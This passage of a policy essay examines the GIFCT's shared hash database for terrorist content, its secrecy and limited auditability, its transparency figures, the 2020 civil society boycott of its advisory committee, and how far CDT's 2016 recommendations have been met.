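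In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice upheld a copyright rule that requires large platforms to make their best efforts to keep unauthorised works off their services. The judges recognised that this could require platforms to filter uploads automatically and that it limited free expression, but found that the law contained enough protection for lawful uploads. Llansó and colleagues had written two years earlier that freedom of expression doctrines generally prohibit mandatory filtering of this kind, a claim that fits American law better than European law.

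They recommended that governments neither require filters nor make a platform's protection from liability depend on using them. They preferred voluntary use, with complaint procedures and human oversight. They wanted platforms to keep using automation, and compared online media without it to an email inbox without a spam filter.

Blocking a video affects the user in the same way whether the company acts voluntarily or under a legal duty. The case for voluntary filters therefore has to be that a company can correct or abandon a bad one and a user can try another platform. Both are harder when platforms share a list and governments expect them to use it.

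In the EU, it is already hard to separate voluntary use of automated tools from use required by law. The 2021 regulation on terrorist content does not oblige any platform to use such tools, but it lets authorities demand protective measures from any platform that has received two removal orders within a year. Meta chose its tools itself under this law. In its reports under the regulation, which Vargas Penagos examined, Meta says that it uses GIFCT hashes alongside its own matching system, and that with these tools terrorist content "never reaches" Facebook or Instagram.

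## Secrecy, audit and the role of civil society

Nobody outside Meta can test its statement that terrorist content "never reaches" its services, because the public never sees what the filters block. CDT foresaw this kind of problem in December 2016, when it asked the founding companies to report regularly on the database, let users appeal, and let independent outsiders examine the listed material. In 2020, CDT joined other groups in complaining that civil society had no real say in the GIFCT.

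A company could grant any of these requests without the others. Published totals do not help a user whose video has disappeared. An appeal can restore that video, but it does not show how many similar mistakes remain. An audit could estimate that number, but auditors would not decide what belongs on the list.

### Why a list of hashes is hard to inspect

The database contains hashes and labels but no videos, so neither an outsider nor the GIFCT can see the original content from the database alone. To check the quality of the entries in 2022, the GIFCT had to ask several members to examine random samples of hashes they had added themselves. GIFCT (2022) reports that they found no significant errors, though a very small number of hashes had the wrong label and an even smaller number did not belong in the database. It gives no sample sizes or error rates.

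For a small percentage of the sampled hashes, the company no longer had the original file. The GIFCT generally keeps such hashes so that members can still recognise new copies. A hash can therefore keep blocking a video after the original file is gone, and nobody can review the decision to list it until someone uploads the video again.

Companies could keep the originals for longer, but Just Security's *GIFCT* reported in 2020 that the companies believed European privacy law prevented them from holding such a collection. Its writer, who worked for the Committee to Protect Journalists and belonged to a GIFCT working group on transparency, wanted lawmakers to correct that belief and reconcile privacy with outside review.

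Some checks would not need the originals. A human rights group with its own archive could hash each of its videos and look for matches in the database. The Syrian Archive could use this method to find out how much of the missing Syrian footage is on the shared list, but only for videos it had saved.

The same test would help a propagandist, who could edit a banned video, check it against the list and keep editing until it no longer matched. This risk is a good reason not to publish the hashes but a much weaker reason to refuse an audit, because auditors could run the comparison on the GIFCT's own systems and publish only the totals.

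Auditors could check a random sample instead of the whole database. Suppose they viewed the originals of 1,000 of the 408,000 distinct items and found that ten did not meet the criteria. They could then estimate that about 4,000 items in the database were wrongly included, with a likely range of roughly 2,200 to 7,500. Missing originals would weaken the estimate, especially if companies had judged their older entries less carefully and had also deleted more of those files.

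The closest thing to an outside review so far came from a 2024 working group. According to VOX-Pol's *Hash-Sharing Database Review*, the group examined the inclusion criteria, and START, an American research consortium on terrorism, helped draw up recommendations on transparency and accuracy. The GIFCT planned to implement these during 2025. Reviewing the criteria is useful, but it can't show whether companies have applied them correctly.

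### What the published figures reveal

The GIFCT has issued a transparency report every year since 2019, and the reports have become more detailed. GIFCT (2022) also published the criteria for inclusion.

GIFCT's published figures show that many hashes have been removed from its database. In late 2022, 10.27 per cent of the 2.1 million hashes, or about 216,000, carried the label for a killing in Udaipur, India, which the attackers had filmed. By the end of 2025, that number had fallen to 119,764. Over the same period, the number for the 2022 supermarket attack in Buffalo, New York, fell from about 71,000 to 46,280. Members may withdraw a hash because they made a mistake, another member objected, a group's use of the material has changed, or they no longer have the original. GIFCT lists these reasons but does not say how many hashes were withdrawn for each, so outsiders cannot tell whether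 the removal of nearly 100,000 Udaipur hashes corrected a large error or was routine maintenance.

The figures on disagreement between members are also hard to interpret. Members have been able to give feedback on one another's entries since 2019, and by late 2022 about 34,000 hashes, or 1.6 per cent, had received feedback. For 6 per cent of those, or roughly 2,000 hashes, a member thought the content did not meet the criteria. The GIFCT warned against applying this rate to the whole database, because members do not choose at random which hashes to comment on.

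A year later the rate of disagreement had fallen almost to zero. GIFCT's *Annual and Transparency Report 2023* (2024) records feedback on about 45,000 hashes and puts disagreement over the criteria at under 0.01 per cent of them, which would be fewer than five. Members had removed some disputed entries in the meantime, which may explain part of the fall, but a change in GIFCT's counting method could also have produced it.

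At the end of 2025, the share of hashes with feedback was still about 2 per cent. For the rest, the only recorded judgement is that of the company that added the hash.

Feedback can correct mistakes when members give it. In 2022 one company questioned two hashes, and the member that had added them rechecked the content. It was a music video with nothing violent, graphic or explicit in it, so the member withdrew the hashes. The GIFCT did not report how long the hashes had been in the database or how many uploads they had blocked.

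### The dispute of 2020

As the GIFCT was becoming an independent organisation, it invited civil society groups to apply for seats on its new Independent Advisory Committee. On 25 February 2020, CDT and other human rights and civil liberties groups wrote to Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter to say they would not apply. They wrote that their presence would be "window-dressing" unless the GIFCT changed course.

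The groups objected above all to governments' seats on the committee. Officials could use their influence there to get companies to remove lawful speech worldwide under the companies' own rules, and so avoid the checks that apply to formal government action. The groups also feared for their own independence, because some might receive money from governments on the committee and others might face surveillance or reprisals from them. They complained that governments had helped negotiate the GIFCT's future while the companies barely consulted civil society.

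The groups asked for an independent assessment of human rights risks, an external audit of the hashed material, and more public information. They anticipated the reply that the database contains no content to audit, so they proposed that the GIFCT or its members keep an up-to-date collection of that material.

Published copies of the letter have different signatories. The Human Rights Watch copy lists 18 organisations. The copy from the Association for Progressive Communications (APC) lists 15 and leaves out ARTICLE 19, SMEX and WITNESS.

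In July, 16 organisations wrote to Nicholas Rasmussen, a former American official and the first executive director of the GIFCT as an independent body. Rights and Security International's *RSI Joins Human Rights NGOs in Coalition Letter* dates this second letter to 28 July and says that CDT organised it. The groups told Rasmussen that an earlier private reply from the GIFCT had not dealt with their concerns. They also asked for his views on encryption because he had spoken about its dangers to national security while in government.

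The groups acknowledged that their refusal left the committee "composed almost entirely of government officials and academics", and so without many of the people most likely to challenge the officials. Some of the groups joined the GIFCT's working groups instead, where they could contribute expertise without lending their names to its governance.

A month later, Evelyn Douek and Quinta Jurecic interviewed Llansó for a Lawfare podcast, *Emma Llansó on the Most Important Content Moderation Database* (Patja, Douek and colleagues, 2020). She explained why the database deserved attention and why it worried her. Despite her concerns, she worked with the GIFCT. In 2022 she wrote a working-group report with Tom Thorley, its director of technology, and Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, on ways to study how platforms' algorithms spread terrorist content.

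### The human rights assessment

The GIFCT met the first of the groups' demands fairly quickly. In December 2020 it commissioned the human rights assessment from Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), and published the full text in July 2021. BSR consulted more than 40 people and organisations and made 47 recommendations. *HRIA Response Letter by Nick Rasmussen* (2021) sorted the recommendations into work already under way, work for the next six to twelve months and longer-term matters.

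The middle group included a human rights policy, which the GIFCT adopted in 2022. The last group included most of CDT's requests for outside scrutiny. Rasmussen agreed only to explore third-party reviews of the database, access for researchers, and a requirement that members publish how they use the hashes.

That last requirement would help test Llansó's prediction that small companies will simply block whatever is on the list. The evidence so far is anecdotal. According to Just Security, one small company said at a GIFCT event in 2019 that it wanted a "plug-and-play" list because it could not moderate content itself. BSR recommended developing measures of how members use the database, and in 2022 the GIFCT put the matter off for further discussion.

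One of BSR's proposals was that the GIFCT publish summaries of the minutes of its board and advisory committee. In its 2022 progress report, the GIFCT instead said that the two bodies and its staff now shared minutes with one another, which gives the public no information.

### CDT's ten recommendations by 2026

In 2016, CDT made ten recommendations for the companies to follow if they went ahead with the database. The first two concern government pressure, the next four the growth of the list, and the last four accountability.

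| What CDT asked for in 2016 | What the GIFCT had done by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Refuse every hash from anyone acting for a government | Mostly done. Governments have no access and cannot add hashes directly. No evidence found of a rule on material that a government first reported to a company. |
| Announce any government attempt to add hashes, and challenge gag orders | Partly done. The GIFCT reported no formal government requests for data or access in 2022 or 2023. No evidence found of a promise to challenge gag orders. |
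| Publish a clear rule that sets a very high bar for inclusion | Partly done. The criteria are public, but they have become broader. |
| Protect images and videos that journalists use | No evidence found of such a mechanism. The criteria exclude bystanders' footage of attacks, but news reports may also use attackers' footage. |
| Let only senior staff add hashes, after careful review | No evidence found. In 2021 Rasmussen listed compulsory human review as a longer-term matter. |
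| Let members challenge one another's entries | Done, through the feedback tool. |
| Require members to let users appeal against the removal of a post | Mostly done. Members must have an appeals process. No evidence found of an appeal to the GIFCT itself. |
| Report regularly on the database and its effect on removals | Partly done. Annual reports describe the contents. No evidence found of figures for the removals that result. |
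| Delay each new hash so that the user can appeal first | No evidence found. |
| Allow regular independent assessment of the listed material | No evidence found. Members sampled their own hashes in 2022. |

Despite the ban on hashes from governments, a company can still remove a video after a government report and then share the hash, as CDT pointed out in 2016. The GIFCT could make this visible by requiring a label for material that a government reported.

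The rule on appeals has a similar gap. Before 2022 it did not cover every company using the database, because five of the 14 with access in July 2021 had never joined the GIFCT. The GIFCT has since withdrawn their access. But a user whose video disappears from several services may still need to appeal to each one. Winning one appeal does not remove the entry from the database, because the company that added it has to withdraw it, perhaps after another member objects.

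A delay before sharing hashes would prevent some of this, but after an attack like Christchurch it would defeat the purpose of the database. The GIFCT could exempt such emergencies. Only about 13 per cent of the hashes at the end of 2025 were labelled with a particular attack, so a delay might be practical for much of the rest, though new propaganda would spread further during the delay.

### Who has a say

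The GIFCT's directors defend the presence of governments on practical grounds. Naureen Chowdhury Fink, who succeeded Rasmussen, wrote in the 2023 report that no single sector or state could deal with terrorist content alone. After an attack, the GIFCT exchanges information with the governments concerned. Its human rights policy adds that states have a duty to protect human rights and companies have a responsibility to respect them. These are good reasons to talk to governments, but they do not show that officials need permanent seats on the body that advises the board.

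By March 2025 the committee had ten members from civil society, eight from governments and two from international organisations, according to GIFCT's *Independent Advisory Committee Annual Report 2024 and Forward Plan for 2025* (2025). It was better balanced than the groups described in 2020, although GIFCT may be using a broader definition of civil society. The committee can only advise, and the board and GIFCT may ignore its recommendations as long as they give reasons.

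In the same report, the committee also encouraged the GIFCT to consider widening the database "beyond UN terrorist listings", after consulting governments, companies and human rights groups. A year earlier Ghayda Hassan, then the committee's chair, had urged the GIFCT to look past official lists of terrorists and find solutions for "borderline content", in which she included dehumanisation and misinformation.

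CDT feared this kind of expansion, but it can't be attributed only to the governments on the committee. The groups that wrote in 2020 had themselves criticised the database for concentrating on Islamist material, and correcting that bias means adding other material. None of the committee's three priorities for 2025 concerned outside inspection of the database, which is more telling than the expansion.

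Companies still hold every seat on the Operating Board. In 2021 Rasmussen promised to review after two years whether to open it to other groups. The GIFCT revised the board's rules in 2024, but the two seats it added went to member companies.

Civil society could also take part through the Christchurch Call, in which more than 50 governments and the largest platforms pledged to "eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online". Just Security described the GIFCT as the main means of carrying out this pledge. As part of that work, the companies devised their procedure for sharing hashes after filmed attacks. Llansó joined the Call's Advisory Network, although CDT had refused to apply for the GIFCT's committee. She does not seem to have publicly explained the difference or described her work on the network. One plausible reason for the difference is that the network advised governments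 and companies from outside, whereas committee members sat alongside officials inside an organisation that companies controlled.

Membership of the network did give critics access to political leaders. Another member, who wrote the Just Security article, asked Jacinda Ardern, then New Zealand's prime minister, at a meeting how much legitimate journalism, human rights documentation and other protected speech it was acceptable to lose in trying to eliminate terrorist content. Ardern did not answer.
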